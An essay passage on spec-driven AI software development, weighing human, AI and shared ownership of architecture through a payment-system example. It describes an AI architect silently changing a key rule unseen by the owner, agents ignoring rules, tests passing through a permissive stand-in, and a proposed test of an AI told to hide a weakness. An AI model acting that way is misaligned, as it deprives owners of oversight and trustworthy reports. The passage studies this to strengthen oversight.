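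Tools for the method mostly follow the same sequence. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a file of principles for the whole project. One principle might be that all money calculations must go through one module. The user then describes what the program should do and why. An AI turns the description into a technical plan and the plan into a list of tasks, which agents carry out. The user can correct each document before the next step begins. The principles act as design rules, and the plan contains most of the architecture.

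A person who reviews the plan before the code is written can correct a mistake by changing a sentence instead of rewriting five modules. An engineer who can't follow 100,000 lines of code can still read a page of rules. But an AI can easily produce a 60-page specification, and people may approve it with as little thought as they give to code.

There is little good evidence that people catch bad architecture at this stage. Díaz and colleagues know of no peer-reviewed study that measures the method's effects, and present their own article as a starting point rather than a tested theory.

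Individual cases are not very encouraging. Lin's instructions for the browser left out JavaScript, and even Parnas included an unnecessary restriction in his specification for the keyword index. Agents may also ignore people's well-written rules, as they often did in the study by Yu and colleagues.

Agents make it easy to follow Brooks's advice about prototypes. A team could have them build a rough version in a day, use it, decide on the rules and then throw the rough version away. The person would then judge the design with some experience of how it works, which a document alone can't provide.

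### A payment system with five modules

An imaginary online shop shows what each arrangement leaves to people. Its payment system has five modules. Checkout displays the amount due, and Charges sends the payment request to the bank. Ledger records every payment, Refunds returns money, and Reconciliation compares the ledger with the bank's statements.

The modules need a shared rule for what happens when a connection fails. Suppose the bank charges a customer $100 for an order, but its reply never arrives. Checkout tries again, and the customer pays $200. A design rule prevents this by giving every order one payment identifier. If Charges receives an identifier for the second time, it returns the earlier result without contacting the bank.

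| Decision | Person holds the design | AI holds the design | Shared arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most, such as never charging a customer twice | Person | Person | Person |
| How to divide the system into modules | Person | AI | AI proposes, person approves |
| One payment identifier for each order | Person | AI | Person, as a rule |
| Whether anyone may change an old ledger entry | Person | AI | Person, as a rule |
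| Which record to trust when ledger and bank disagree | Person | AI | Person, as a rule |
| The functions through which modules use each other | Person | AI | AI |
| Tables and algorithms inside a module | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Whether a later change fits the design | Person | AI | AI, unless a rule has to change |

A year later, the shop's owner wants to let customers split a payment between a gift card and a credit card. An agent changes Checkout to request a $30 charge to the gift card and then a $70 charge to the credit card, both with the order's identifier. Charges treats the second request as a repeat and reports success, so the shop ships a $100 order and collects $30. The agent's tests may well pass if they replace Charges with a stand-in that approves everything. The rule should have required one identifier for each intended charge instead of one for each order.

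A human architect who remembers the reason for the rule would see the problem as soon as the request arrived, but one who has approved 50 other changes that day might miss it.

An AI architect would be more likely to notice, because it can check every use of the identifier in seconds. It would then correct the rule itself. The owner, who sees only a working feature for split payments, may never learn that the protection against double charging has changed. This change is an improvement, but the owner would be just as unlikely to learn of a harmful one.

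In the shared arrangement, an agent that noticed the conflict would have to ask whether one order may have several payment identifiers. The owner, or an engineer who knows the business, can answer that without reading code. But an agent that didn't notice would follow the rule and still lose the shop $70. So the shared arrangement, like the second, needs an AI that knows the whole design. In the shared arrangement, however, that AI can't change the most important rules without a person finding out.

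That protection is more useful in some programs than in others. A payment system has a few rules that would be expensive to break, and people can state most of them in a sentence each. In a video editor, coherence may depend on hundreds of small choices about how the tools behave, which no short list of rules would cover.

### Evidence that would decide between the arrangements

The dispute depends largely on whether people can recognise a bad architecture, and at what stage. Researchers could test this by designing several payment systems with a known weakness, such as the one that let a false bank statement rewrite the ledger. Some engineers would see only the individual changes, spread over several weeks. Others would see a one-page list of rules and a plan before any code existed, and a third group would also try a rough version. AI reviewers would examine the same material. The researchers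 would count the weaknesses each group found and how often it objected to a sound design.

Repeating the test with programs of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines would show whether people fall behind AI reviewers as a program grows. If engineers with the full code did nearly as well as the AI reviewers even on the largest programs, a human architect would remain practical, and the safety argument would favour having one. If people missed most weaknesses in the code but found them in the rules, that would favour the shared arrangement. If people missed most weaknesses in both the code and the rules while AI reviewers found them, an AI architect would be easier to justify.

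Such a result would cover only honest mistakes. In a further round, the researchers would instruct the AI architect to hide a weakness, even when answering reviewers' questions. An arrangement that finds accidental weaknesses but not deliberate ones would be safe only with an AI that people had other reasons to trust.
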